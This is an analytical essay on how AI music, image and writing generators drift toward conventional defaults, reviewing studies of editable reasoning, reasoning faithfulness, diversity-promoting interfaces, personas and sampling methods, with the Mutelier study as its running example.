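### The 7/8 groove and the Cantonese opera phrase

Every time the songwriter asked the prompt-only version for music in 7/8, it produced 4/4. The visible-reasoning version showed him a step that explained why, "irregular rhythm → normalize to 4/4". He could not change it, and there were so many other lines that he "didn't know where to begin". The music moved further from his idea with each attempt. In Mutelier, he replaced the step with "keep 7/8 pulse", and the next output stayed in 7/8.

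The second case ended less well. A professional musician asked for a phrase in the style of Cantonese opera, with open fifths and sliding ornaments. The prompt-only version replaced the slides with fixed pitches and filled in the fifths to make full triads. In the visible-reasoning version, he found the step "open fifth → expand to triad" and saw it return even after he typed "do not expand". In Mutelier, he deleted the step and added "retain open fifths, keep sliding ornaments", but the next phrase it generated "did not fully respect this choice". He still valued the edit because it let him insist that the system stop redefining what counted as legitimate in his tradition.

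Perhaps no edit to the system's reasoning could have produced the missing slides. Hu and colleagues do not explain how GPT-4o's output was turned into sound, but if the model wrote notes as whole-number pitches, it could not have written a slide. An interface like this would be more useful if it showed musicians which requests the system could not carry out.

The paper's descriptions of its interviewees conflict in places. The text attributes the opera request to participant A2, but the participant table lists A2 as a conservatory professor of contemporary classical music and Cantonese opera as A1's field. Elsewhere, A1 tells a very similar story about open fifths in festival music, so the two accounts may come from one person. If so, the evidence about minority traditions rests on a single musician whose edit only partly worked. The songwriter has three years' experience in the table and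 four in the text, but this doesn't affect his case.

### Why seeing the steps may not be enough

Hu and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes people aware of a system's assumptions but gives them no control over those assumptions. They cite research on automated decisions in which transparency mainly made people feel better informed, while being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. The songwriter's experience fits this argument, since seeing the step that changed his rhythm informed him but did not help him get 7/8.

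Hu and colleagues add that even an editable list does not protect minority styles, because people only question what they recognise as a choice. One beginner asked for something bright with unusual colours and kept getting piano in C major. After a few attempts he concluded that this was what "bright" meant and stopped asking for other instruments. He had no reason to edit a step he thought was correct, so the system would have to point out the default. They also note that art often advances by breaking conventions, as when Schoenberg abandoned traditional keys, while a model trained on past work tends to reinforce them.

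The argument about visibility is sound, but being able to edit the reasoning may not be enough either. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Hippo, a tool that turns a language model's long reasoning into a tree of short, editable points. Sixteen people used Hippo and a simpler version, which showed the same kind of reasoning as editable text, to think through personal dilemmas such as whether to take over their ageing parents' finances. One participant said of the simpler version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start", which is almost exactly what the songwriter said about reasoning he could not edit. Only four of the 16 typed in their own experiences or opinions, and the rest deleted text or changed nothing.

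All 16 participants gave feedback when Hippo stopped to ask about an assumption the model had made about them, but they seldom changed the tree otherwise. This supports the idea behind drift notices, which also direct attention to one decision. Interruptions can annoy people, though, and one participant began to doubt the model because it asked for confirmation so often.

### What the ratings measure

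Mutelier scored higher partly because of how the questionnaire was written. Musicians rated whether they could challenge specific steps of the system's reasoning, which was impossible in a version that displayed no steps. When testing Hippo, Pang and colleagues made the text in their comparison version editable because they expected an uneditable one to score lower on control almost automatically. Hippo still raised the average rating for control from 4.2 to 5.8 out of 7. Satisfaction with the final answer rose only from 5.5 to 6.1, which could be due to chance in so small a group. A stronger feeling of control therefore does not guarantee a result that people like better.

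Explanations can also change how people judge the same music. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Associative Chain*, played the same eight generated pieces to two groups of 30 people. Both groups knew the theme of each piece, such as fire or a train journey. One group also saw a chain of explanation, for instance that a fast tempo stood for leaping flames. That group rated the music as easier to understand and closer to its theme, and the gain in understanding was larger for unconventional pieces.

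This result is encouraging for minority styles, since an explanation may help listeners accept unfamiliar music. It also shows that higher ratings for a tool with visible steps are weak evidence that its music is different. The explanations described the features specified in the prompts, so listeners may have credited some pieces with features that the generator left out.

Hu and colleagues present their ratings only as radar plots, charts whose axes spread out from a centre. They give no table of averages, no measure of how much the musicians disagreed and no significance tests, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the differences are. They logged edits, disputes and branches but do not report the counts. If most of the 180 musicians edited as rarely as Hippo's users did, the six interviews would describe unusually active users.

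The study's most serious gap is that it did not measure the music itself. It did not count how often each version returned 4/4 when a musician had asked for something else, or C major when the key was open. The plurality ratings show only whether people felt that the tool protected their unusual ideas. Such feelings can be unreliable, as they were for the students who designed websites.

### Whether the displayed steps control the music

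A musician uses the list of steps to find out why the music came out as it did and to change what comes next. The list could give the wrong explanation and still help the musician make changes. GPT-4o may have changed the 7/8 groove to 4/4 simply because four-beat patterns were far more likely, and then written "normalize to 4/4" as a plausible description. In that case, deleting the line would leave the cause in place, but the new instruction, "keep 7/8 pulse", might still work the way any clear instruction does.

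Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this in 12 openly available language models that reason in writing before they answer. They gave each model a problem, then gave it the same problem with flawed reasoning inserted. To count as faithful, the model's reasoning and answer had to agree with each other both times, unless the model explained the change, and the insertion had to change at least one of them. The models failed this test in 49.7% of cases. Failures were more common in mathematics and programming than in law or paper review, where several lines of argument can be reasonable. Composing music may be more like law and paper review, but the study did not include it.

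*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers gave a small Qwen model chains of invented facts. In a simplified version, the model is told that A's teacher is B and that B's neighbour is C, and has to name the neighbour of A's teacher. It writes "B" as an intermediate step and then answers "C". The researchers replaced the network's internal activity at "B" with activity from a run in which A's teacher was D. If the answer changed to D's neighbour, the model had used the step.

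This happened for 76.9% of the steps. Changing the written word instead changed the answer to match 88.2% of the time. In the 851 cases that allowed a direct comparison, 111 answers changed only when the text changed and 14 changed only when the internal activity did. Text editing therefore overstated the role of the original step by 11.4 percentage points (97 of 851). A model may reread its altered text and follow it, even if it had not relied on that step before.

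The higher figure is more relevant to a Mutelier user who wants to change the music, because the user edits text. The lower figure is relevant to whether the list explains the earlier result. Both figures come from a small model doing simple lookups, and neither is an estimate for GPT-4o or for music. An even smaller model from the same family was much less faithful, especially on long chains.

Editing open-ended reasoning seems to be less dependable. In tests on decision-making, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning had small, unstable effects. Sentences with the same meaning had larger effects when the model generated them itself at that point. Models also often brought back an idea after the researchers removed it, and important planning steps were particularly hard to remove. The opera musician's edit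 could have failed in this way, with the model dropping the line about triads but later returning to the same plan.

Other evidence favours editing. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to correct a model's mistakes on difficult exam questions, pointing out the error in a follow-up message and editing the faulty step directly. With GPT-4o, editing fixed 78.9% of the targeted errors and messages fixed 67.4%. In many of the tests, however, a program with the reference solution took the place of the user. A musician has no reference solution and may not know which step made a phrase disappointing.

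Their system also highlighted the edit, removed most of the text after it and had a second model rewrite the result as a new prompt. Without this text processing, the correction rate fell by 23%. Zhou and colleagues found that a model might otherwise repeat its old continuation because the revised input still looked so much like the original. If Mutelier kept the later steps after an edit, those steps could have pulled the music back towards the default.

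Mutelier's edits probably reached GPT-4o as a longer prompt. Han and colleagues report that the reasoning of companies' closed models is difficult to alter directly, and that these models often mistake inserted reasoning for a user message. If the edits did work as a prompt, the reasoning surface guides users in writing better prompts, which can be valuable in itself. A music teacher in Hu and colleagues' study objected to a step that softened a harsh chord, then realised that the request had been vague. The teacher rewrote it as "leave dissonance unresolved for tension", and the system adjusted. The list likewise showed the songwriter which assumption he had to contradict.

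A simple experiment could show how much the editing itself contributes. Researchers could test four versions of the 7/8 request: unchanged, with "keep 7/8 pulse" added to the ordinary prompt, with the "normalize" step deleted, and with both changes. They would need to run each version many times and have listeners who know the rhythm judge the results. The opera musician's instruction "do not expand" failed, which suggests that a prompt alone does less than an edit, but this is one case, and the edit did not fully work either.

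### Music generators that follow a written plan

In some newer music generators, the stage that produces the sound takes the written plan as input, so editing the plan can affect the result more directly. The experiment with YuE2 shows that such a plan can have a large effect. Replacing only the score made many more songs recognisable as metal or blues.

The system in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) also writes a score in ABC notation first. Its developers had a separate language model revise the score and gave the revision to the music model. The resulting songs rated higher on all seven quality measures than songs made from the unrevised score. Their average across all measures was only 0.08 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than that of songs made without any plan. The test measured quality, so it does not show whether particular changes to the score were audible. An editor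 that applies textbook music theory might also remove irregularities that a musician wants to keep.

A plan can include only what its format can express, and users may be unable to read all of it. Gong and colleagues explain that ACE-Step's plan covers duration, structure, tempo and key. According to *MusicLayout* (2026), however, the rest of the plan is implicit in ACE-Step's audio codes, where nobody can read it. MusicLayout puts more of the arrangement, including sections, repetitions and instruments, on a timeline that users can adjust.

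*MusicWeaver* (2025) describes a way to ensure that an edit at least reaches the plan. The user types an instruction, and a language model translates it into a series of formal changes. A program checks these changes, allows one attempt at repair and rejects the whole series if it is still invalid. The user sees the difference between the old plan and the new one before the system produces any sound. With such a display, the opera musician could have checked whether the plan kept his open fifths. If it did but the music still contained triads, he would have known that a later stage was at fault and that further edits to the plan were unlikely to help.

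### How a system could detect drift

Hu and colleagues do not explain how Mutelier detects that the output has returned to a default, and each obvious method has a weakness. Comparing the music with the request would catch a 7/8 groove that came back in 4/4, but not the student's C major, because she had never mentioned a key. Checking for common choices such as C major and 4/4 would interrupt most pop songwriters, who want 4/4. Comparing each version with the one before would catch the gradual smoothing of the synthesizer sound but miss a piece that was conventional from the start.

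All these methods also require the system to recognise the unusual feature, and beat detectors are least reliable on uneven metres. Hu and colleagues warn that musicians may come to rely on the system's criteria for what counts as different. The detector would not protect a tradition whose features it cannot recognise.

Drift also occurs outside music. In *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026), a study of AI video tools, it was a theme for 11 of 12 participants in the preliminary research. The study also reports the worry that AI replaces a creator's direction with common patterns. Saving earlier versions may provide some protection without a detector. *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026) describes DesignTrace, a tool that keeps a visual record of every version so that designers can return to an earlier one and branch off from there. The songwriter could have recovered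 his synthesizer sound this way because he had noticed the change, but the beginner who assumed piano in C was the right answer would still have needed an alert.

Hu and colleagues conclude that only the safeguards for plurality kept unusual features from disappearing, but their experiment cannot show this because Mutelier combined editing, notices and branches, and no group had editing alone. A fairer test would add a version with only editable steps and another with only notices and branches. No later version of Mutelier or replication of the study is known.

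Wu and colleagues' study is the closest later one, although it has a different focus and did not test a working AI tool. In its other experiment, which supplied the prompts for the eight pieces, 188 people planned music for set themes and wrote prompts without using a live AI system. Half used a staged method that led from a story through simple contrasts, such as high or low and fast or slow, to musical features. The other half had a reference sheet of musical terms. People who used the staged method rated their sense of control about 0.3 points higher out of 7 and tended to take longer. They also often made similar choices. For a picture of fire, most chose "high" and "strong", and their descriptions often asked for a crescendo. For the more complex train journey, Wu and colleagues judged this group's descriptions more varied than the other group's, but they based this on word clouds and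 did not measure variety.

An interface that guides people through the same steps can therefore introduce defaults of its own. Drift notices carry a similar risk. If Mutelier offered every pop songwriter the same 7/8 branch, each song might be more unusual than it would otherwise have been, but the songs might also be more like one another. The musicians worked on set tasks with all three versions, so Hu and colleagues could have checked for this, but they did not compare the finished pieces.

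## Other interfaces that widen the choice

A writer who sees only one AI answer cannot tell how many other people received a similar one. Mutelier is designed to warn users about defaults, but a tool can also just show them the typical answer.

### Showing what is typical

In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a writing tool that answers each request 12 times before it shows the user anything. It turns the answers into embeddings and treats their average as the typical answer. A map shows the 12 answers as points, with a yellow zone where they crowd together, and users can add their own draft to see how close it comes. They then use a slider to push the next answer away from the typical one.

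The slider works with two language models, one larger than the other. Each model scores every possible next word, and the tool combines the scores:

new score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

The slider sets λ, from 0 to 1.5. Suppose a story begins "Elias was a", and the larger model scores "baker" 8 and "cartographer" 6, while the smaller one scores them 7 and 2. With λ at 1.2, "baker" gets 8 − 8.4 = −0.4 and "cartographer" gets 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, so the less obvious word ranks higher. But a nonsensical next word such as "of", with scores of −5 and −10, would get −5 + 12 = 7, higher than both. The tool therefore excludes words to which the larger model gives a very low probability. When the researchers switched off the tool's fluency rules, it wrote gibberish.

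The paper reports that the tool increased "semantic diversity", measured as distance from the typical answer, by 85% to 167%, based on 30 requests. The 85% increase was in creative writing, where the distance rose from 0.27 to 0.50. Variety among the tool's answers to one request rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.49. This second measure is the relevant one for collective diversity because it estimates how much the results would differ if many people sent the same request.

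A further test on creative requests used settings beyond the slider's range to examine the effect of a stronger push. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for the larger model to predict. A value of 6 means each word was about as hard to predict as a choice among six equally likely words.

| λ | Distance from the typical answer | Variety among answers | Similarity to the request | Perplexity |
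|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 73 |
| 1.8 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 118 |
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 151 |

At the strongest setting, the answers were far from the old default but almost as similar to one another as they had been without the tool, so the tool had largely replaced one default with another. In brainstorming tasks, variety did not fall back in this way. The answers also moved away from the request. This is not necessarily a fault, since an original story may share little wording with its prompt, but some of the extra distance could come from answers that were off topic.

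The tool also finds phrases that appear in at least two of the 12 answers and lowers the score of every word in them. Used alone, this step cut the number of stock phrases per creative answer from 1.38 to 0.14. The distance from the typical answer rose only from 0.29 to 0.32, so a story can evidently lose its stock phrases and keep much the same content.

Some of the tool's other rules would harm particular styles. In creative mode it never repeats a sequence of four tokens, so it cannot write a song with a chorus or a poem with a refrain. It also blocks nearly all letters outside the basic English alphabet, which excludes Arabic, Bengali and the name Zoë.

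Khan and Wester asked 16 regular AI users to rate answers from four systems on three writing tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers written with λ at 1.2 scored 3.60 for usefulness and 3.92 for coherence, compared with 3.10 and 3.48 for ordinary answers. Ratings of usefulness and coherence differed significantly between the four systems. Originality, which the tool should improve most, scored 3.40 compared with 2.85, but its ratings did not differ significantly between the systems. Each system supplied only one answer per task, so a few lucky answers could account for the results. The participants judged finished texts and did not write with the tool.

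Before hearing an explanation, only four of the 16 participants understood that the map's yellow zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. That misreading could push users towards the default. Khan and Wester suggest labelling the zone "common" so that nobody reads it as "good".

### Choosing a picture instead of rewriting a prompt

When people do not get the picture they want, either the model cannot make it or they cannot get the model to make it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two causes:

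total shortfall = (best possible result − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − what the user gets)

The second bracket is the failure of steerability. To measure it alone, the researchers had a model generate a picture, showed it to someone and gave that person five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model. The model could produce the picture, since it had just done so.

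They tested ten image models from 2024 or earlier, with 277 people and 554 pictures. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Poor descriptions were only part of the problem, because judges found that 54% of the first prompts described the target better than they described the picture the model produced.

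Even the improvement over five attempts owed a lot to luck, since each attempt was another chance at a good picture. The researchers had a language model reword each person's first prompt without seeing any pictures. It achieved 52% of the person's improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts.

Vafa and colleagues then let people steer by choosing between pictures. After a first prompt, the system showed two variations of the current picture, and the user picked one or kept the current one. The variations were random in one version, while in another the system had learned from simulated users how large the changes should be at each stage. The table shows how much closer people's last pictures were to the target than their first, according to a program that scores visual similarity.

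| Method | Gain, varied pictures | Last picture closer than first | Gain, tile patterns | Last picture closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing, random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, learned variations | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The best method's gain was more than twice the gain from rewriting, though the gain from rewriting was small. The learned version was trained and scored with the same similarity program, which may have favoured it. The random version had no such advantage and still did better than text. With 500 participants, this is fairly strong evidence for one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022.

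The experiment gave everyone a target, so its participants were more like the songwriter who knew he wanted 7/8 than a beginner looking for ideas. Choosing would also take longer with music, because people can compare two pictures at a glance but would need five minutes to hear two 30-second clips in each of five rounds. The songwriter would benefit only if some variations were in 7/8.

Easier steering does not necessarily mean more variety. A model that could make only one picture would be perfectly steerable for anyone who wanted that picture. When Vafa and colleagues restricted one model to a few random seeds, people reproduced its pictures more accurately, but the model could make fewer of the pictures they might want.

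An older comparison suggests that choosing between pictures can also make people explore less. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2023) analysed prompts from two early image services. On Stable Diffusion's chat server in August 2022, people got new pictures by writing prompts. On Pick-a-Pic in January 2023, they could click on the better of two pictures, and the site replaced the other with a new variant from the same prompt.

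The researchers matched Pick-a-Pic users with chat-server users who had made a similar number of submissions, counting each click as one submission. The Pick-a-Pic users wrote an average of 8.7 different prompts, compared with 58 for the chat-server users. Pick-a-Pic prompts were also shorter and, unlike those on the chat server, did not get longer with practice. About a quarter of Pick-a-Pic users never changed the subject. Pick-a-Pic users needed roughly four to eight rounds to move as far from their starting topic as a chat-server user moved in one.

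A few heavy users raised these averages, since the median person made only about a dozen submissions on either service. The services also differed in other ways. Pick-a-Pic asked visitors to rate pictures, which gave them a reason to stay with one prompt. Stable Diffusion returned nearly identical pictures for a repeated prompt, so users had to write a new prompt to get a different picture. One-click variants may have reduced exploration, but this comparison is not enough to prove it. Such a reduction would be compatible with the steering experiment, because clicking could bring people closer to one goal while they try fewer goals.

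### Sliders and settings for unusual results

Commercial tools offer a quicker way to ask for something different. Suno's help page *How to Use* describes a Weirdness slider that runs from "Safe" to "Chaos", with the normal result at 50%. According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, a newer Variety slider changes the user's style prompt unless it is set to 0. A musician who has carefully described an unusual style might therefore lose part of it by asking for more variety. If a language model rewrites the prompt, the styles it defaults to could also recur across many people's songs.

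Suno has gone further and released a separate model for exploration. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), describes v6-wild as "less predictable and more varied" than the main model but gives no measurements. Shulman says only paying subscribers can use it. Everyone else gets v6-mini, so free users will still get whatever defaults that model has.

Midjourney, an image generator, has two settings, chaos and weird, that sound similar but have different purposes. Midjourney describes chaos as adding variety to the results, so it should make the pictures from one prompt differ more from each other. Weird should make them all less conventional. According to Midjourney's *Weird*, the setting ranges from 0 to 3,000, and what counts as weird "may change over time". Khan and Wester's results show that pictures could all become weirder without becoming more varied.

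No known independent test has measured whether Suno's or Midjourney's controls increase variety. The Decoder's *Midjourney generates weird images now and can run a lot faster* (2023) compared the weird setting at zero and at maximum for one prompt, about a red-bearded man in the metaverse, and found the second set more "interpretive and creative". A single-prompt comparison is only an illustration, and the software has since changed. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examined 520 Midjourney pictures but kept both settings at 0. An easy first test would be to repeat that study with the settings turned up.

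Studies of music tools have mostly measured how such controls feel to use. In *Evaluating Human-AI Interaction via Usability, User Experience and Acceptance Measures for MMM-C* (2025), composers could steer a system only through its temperature (randomness) setting. They rated their ease of control at 5.23 out of 10 and their wish for more control at 9.54. One wrote that it was "hard to understand the actual effects of the single control", but enjoyed using the system without a specific result in mind. A randomness slider seems to suit people who want to be surprised better than people who want something specific, such as a 7/8 time signature.

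*Live Music Models* (2025) describes an interface for Google's Lyria RealTime with more specific controls: sliders for density, brightness and chaos, and settings for key and tempo. Five music enthusiasts tried it for 20 minutes each, which is too small a test to show whether they moved away from the defaults. A dedicated setting can make a difference, as ACE-Step's time signature field did.

In *Smorph* (2026), musicians described four sounds in words, one for each corner of a square, and then moved around the square to blend them. This let them find sounds they had no name for. One of the six participants said that "every point had some value to add sonically", while another noticed uneven "hot spots" when the descriptions clashed. Because the musicians chose the corners themselves, they should be less likely to all explore the same range of sounds, but the study did not compare the sounds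 they made.

Letting users control smaller parts of a work can also help. Cococo, a 2020 music editor for beginners, let users choose which bars and voices the AI should fill in and gave them a slider to make its output more conventional or more surprising. Magenta, a Google research project on music and art, reports that beginners built their pieces bit by bit and felt more in control of each part and understood it better than if the AI had generated everything at once. Each step gives the user another chance to reject a default, but the reported benefits do not show that the finished pieces were less alike.

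A musician can also supply the unusual feature directly. According to *Suno Guide*, an unofficial manual updated in December 2026, Suno's editing program accepts time signatures such as 7/8. But Suno describes this as a setting for the editing session and has not promised that newly generated music will follow it. Since November 2026, paying users have also been able to upload a MIDI file and ask the model to keep its notes exactly, so the songwriter could write out his 7/8 groove instead of describing it in words. How faithfully Suno follows such files is untested, and a maqam melody would also require the model to follow MIDI's instructions for bending notes.

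### Laying out the alternatives

All these controls require the user to know, or guess, which feature to change. *DimSteer* (2026) tries to remove that requirement for writing. It works out the ways a text for a given prompt could vary and offers a slider for each. A writer who had never thought about how formal a letter sounds might discover the choice from the slider. But if a system finds its sliders by comparing the model's own drafts, a feature that is the same in every draft will not get one. A music version might offer sliders for brightness and tempo but not metre, because every draft was in 4/4.

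*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that generates a set of images from a general description. The user chooses how many images to make, and a gallery displays them with labels for attributes such as ethnicity. The user can then change which labels appear and in what proportions. For example, a user who sees that 18 of 20 pictures of a doctor show a man can ask for ten men and ten women.

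The researchers based the design on interviews with eight people. One said he often needed to look at 20 or more images before choosing one for a presentation. Six considered a set diverse when it covered a wide range of labels. That definition is practical, but the gallery reveals a default only if someone has thought to label it. Twenty doctors who differ in age, sex and ethnicity might still all stand with folded arms in front of the same blurred corridor.

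The musical equivalent would be a list of clips labelled by key, metre and instruments. It might have helped the beginner who decided that "bright" meant piano in C major, since he would have seen bright pieces in other keys. But the labels would have to be right, and beat detectors make the most mistakes on the metres that are most important to show.

### Giving different people different suggestions

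A system can also reduce sameness without asking users to do anything. In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, every AI idea came from the same kind of request. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* repeated the experiment with ideas from ten characters, which ChatGPT invented by combining traits such as cultural background, thinking style and profession. GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots as each character, all about an adventure on another planet. For comparison, the researchers ran the original request 30 times. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale up to 100.

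| Pairs of plots compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Original request, no persona | 91.0 |
| Same persona | 87.4 |
| Different personas | 82.9 |

If ten personas are equally common, two random users share one a tenth of the time, so the average similarity of their plots is

0.1 × 87.4 + 0.9 × 82.9 ≈ 83.4

Adding hundreds of personas of the same kind could lower the similarity score only to 82.9, so ten personas give nearly the whole benefit, at least on this measure. The remaining similarity comes from the shared subject, the three-sentence format and the model.

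The personas may account for only part of the difference. The model wrote each persona's plots as a single list, in which it could avoid repeating itself, whereas the comparison plots came from 30 separate requests to an older model, GPT-4. A fair test would have compared the persona plots with a list that the same model wrote without a persona.

The researchers then had people write stories with access to no plots, one plot or up to five. The table shows how much AI access changed a story's average similarity to the rest of its group, alongside the original results.

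| AI ideas available | Original experiment | With ten personas |
|---|---|---|
| One | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five | +0.72 | −0.36 |

Both decreases could be due to chance, because the study analysed only 97 stories, a third of the original number. An analysis of individual pairs found significantly more variety with one plot, but a more cautious version did not. The paper's conclusion that AI may increase diversity is therefore weakly supported. Its evidence against a large loss of diversity is stronger, because the margin of error of just under one point around each figure rules out increases in similarity as large as those in the original experiment.

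Nobody rated how creative the new stories were, so the study cannot show whether varied plots help individual writers as much as the original ones did.

The personas also raise a problem for minority styles. The most distinctive was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots had people "bouncing like lunatics on air-filled streets". The least distinctive was Elena, a North American interested in graphic novels. The researchers suggest that Elena's background is closer to what the model writes by default. But Carlos reflects how the model portrays someone from the Caribbean, and a system that gave thousands of users a persona like his could spread a stereotype even as its similarity scores improved. For music, recordings by actual Caribbean musicians would be a safer source.

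### Asking for people's own ideas first

An interface could ask people to write down an idea before it shows them any AI suggestions. This is worth trying because the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment moved towards the ideas they had seen. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* offers some indirect support, as it found that stories varied more when a person planned them and AI models did the rest than when AI did everything.

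Early AI help may also have lasting effects. The persona paper describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2025) in which an AI coached people on strategies for generating ideas. Their performance improved at first, but once the coaching stopped, their ideas were less varied as a group than those of people who had received no AI help or whose AI had given them answers. They may have kept using the same strategies. This suggests that designers should be careful about having a tool teach everyone one method before they start.

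None of these experiments used the same people, or similar groups, to compare coming up with ideas before seeing the AI's and doing so afterward. A direct test would randomly assign writers to one order or the other, then measure the quality of their work and its variety across the whole group.

Even if that test succeeded, having an idea first would not be enough for every user. The songwriter had his 7/8 groove in mind when he opened the tool, and it still gave him 4/4. Asking people for their ideas first can keep a suggestion from influencing them, but they still need a model that will carry out those ideas.

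### What the extra choice costs

These designs require different amounts of effort. Personas require none from the user, and adjusting a slider takes a second. Khan and Wester's tool has to write 12 answers the user did not ask for, which makes it slow or expensive for something like a full song. A gallery of 20 pictures is quick to scan, but 20 three-minute songs would take an hour to hear. Writing out a groove in MIDI requires skills that many users of music generators do not have.

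People also do not always want novelty. Only three of Khan and Wester's 16 participants would have turned the slider to its maximum, while 11 wanted to adjust it to the task. Half feared that a strong setting would make the text worse, and one said, "I would always choose coherence over creativity." One preferred to see the common answers and then revise by hand. A control that starts at the usual result suits these people, but most users may then never move it. Starting it higher would affect everyone, including those who want an ordinary result, such as a video producer who needs thirty seconds of background music.

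Another participant worried that if people depended on AI to avoid the common answer, they would eventually reach "saturation". A calculation supports this. Suppose 90% of generated songs are in 4/4 and ten other metres have 1% each. Two random songs then have the same metre 81% of the time. Suppose also that a "surprise me" button always produces 5/4. If half of all users press it, the figure falls to 46%. If everyone does, it rises to 100%, higher than it was without the button.

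A button that chose at random among the ten rarer metres would bring the figure down to 10%, even if everyone pressed it. But the songwriter would get his 7/8 only one time in ten.

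## Changing the sampling, the training or the data

Every generator already makes random choices when it samples, so a company could try to weaken defaults for all its users by making those choices more random. The usual control is temperature. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a new probability

p_T ∝ p^(1/T)

Dividing the results by their sum makes them add up to 1. Suppose a model writes in only three metres and uses them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time at the normal temperature of 1.

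| Metre | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/4 | 99.0% | 90% | 70.3% |
| 3/4 | 1.0% | 9% | 22.2% |
| 7/8 | 0.01% | 1% | 7.4% |

Doubling the temperature makes 7/8 more than seven times as common. It takes the square root of each probability. This would also undo the squaring that typicality bias caused in the earlier example of three story endings. But if post-training had made good endings more likely than bad ones, doubling the temperature would weaken that preference too.

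All three metres in the table are usable, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words or word parts at each step, and most of them would make no sense. Suppose the most likely word has a probability of 90%, ten good alternatives have 0.9% each, and 10,000 unsuitable words share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 2, the most likely word falls to 8% and the ten good alternatives together fall from 9% to 8%, while the unsuitable words rise to 84%.

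Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar problem in real models. They took unfinished texts, tried many possible next words, let the model complete each version and used an AI to judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad words were mixed far down the model's ranking. A cutoff such as min-p, whose benefits researchers dispute, must therefore either let in some bad words or exclude some good ones. If a strict cutoff loses 10% of the good continuations at each of 50 steps, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the good texts remain possible.

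*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how raising the temperature affects whole stories. With ordinary fine-tuned models, higher temperatures lowered the quality ratings given by an AI judge and, beyond a certain point, added no variety.

Music poses a further difficulty because metre is a pattern across many small choices. Making each slice of sound more random would probably disturb the beat before it produced a steady 7/8. YuE2 writes the metre in the opening lines of its score, so a developer could raise the temperature for those lines alone. No known study has tried this.

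### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to counteract typicality bias. It works through the prompt, so anyone can use it with an ordinary chatbot. The user asks for five answers with a probability for each. The prompt can tell the model to sample from all possible answers, or only from those with probabilities below 0.10. The user then keeps the whole list or has a program draw one answer in proportion to the stated probabilities.

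Zhang and colleagues argue that each kind of request has its own most typical reply. "Tell me a joke about coffee" typically gets one particular joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities gets a list that should resemble the range of jokes the model learned before post-training. They tested this by asking for the names of US states. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appeared in a public collection of training text. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

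In creative writing tests with models from 2024 and 2025, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. It also improved human ratings by 25.7% and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. But if it works as intended, it restores the proportions of the training data. That would help against the name Elias, which is rare in ordinary fiction, but much less against 4/4 time, which is common. A user who wanted unusual metres would have to ask for the unlikely answers.

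The probabilities themselves may add little. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for as many answers as possible. They scored each set of answers by its diversity coverage:

coverage = total quality of the distinct answers / (number of answers × highest possible quality)

For example, if 40 of 50 answers are distinct and have an average quality of 3 out of 10, the coverage is 120/500, or 24%.

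On 92 open-ended requests, GPT-4o's coverage with 50 answers was 11.0% when the prompt asked for a simple list and 8.7% when it also asked for probabilities. Both versions scored 7.3% when the instructions were in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put theirs. A small Llama model showed a similar pattern, with scores of 9% to 10%. Asking for probabilities did sometimes help the Llama model on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming countries.

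Both of those models are old, and Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models benefited more. They also reported that their method beat simple lists, but they measured variety with embeddings rather than by counting distinct answers. In both papers, asking for several answers gave more variety than asking for one. Whether the probabilities are worth including probably depends on the model and the task.

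Liu and colleagues found that answers tended to get worse towards the end of a list, and were better on average when requested one at a time. Listing 50 finished songs would also be impractical, but a language model could list 50 short plans with different keys and metres, and a music generator could turn one of them into sound.

### Choosing a different model for each request

Liu and colleagues also tested whether routing, which means sending each request to the most suitable model, could do better. They compared 18 open models on 1,000 requests based on real conversations. For about 70% of the requests, one model clearly had the best coverage, but the best model varied between requests.

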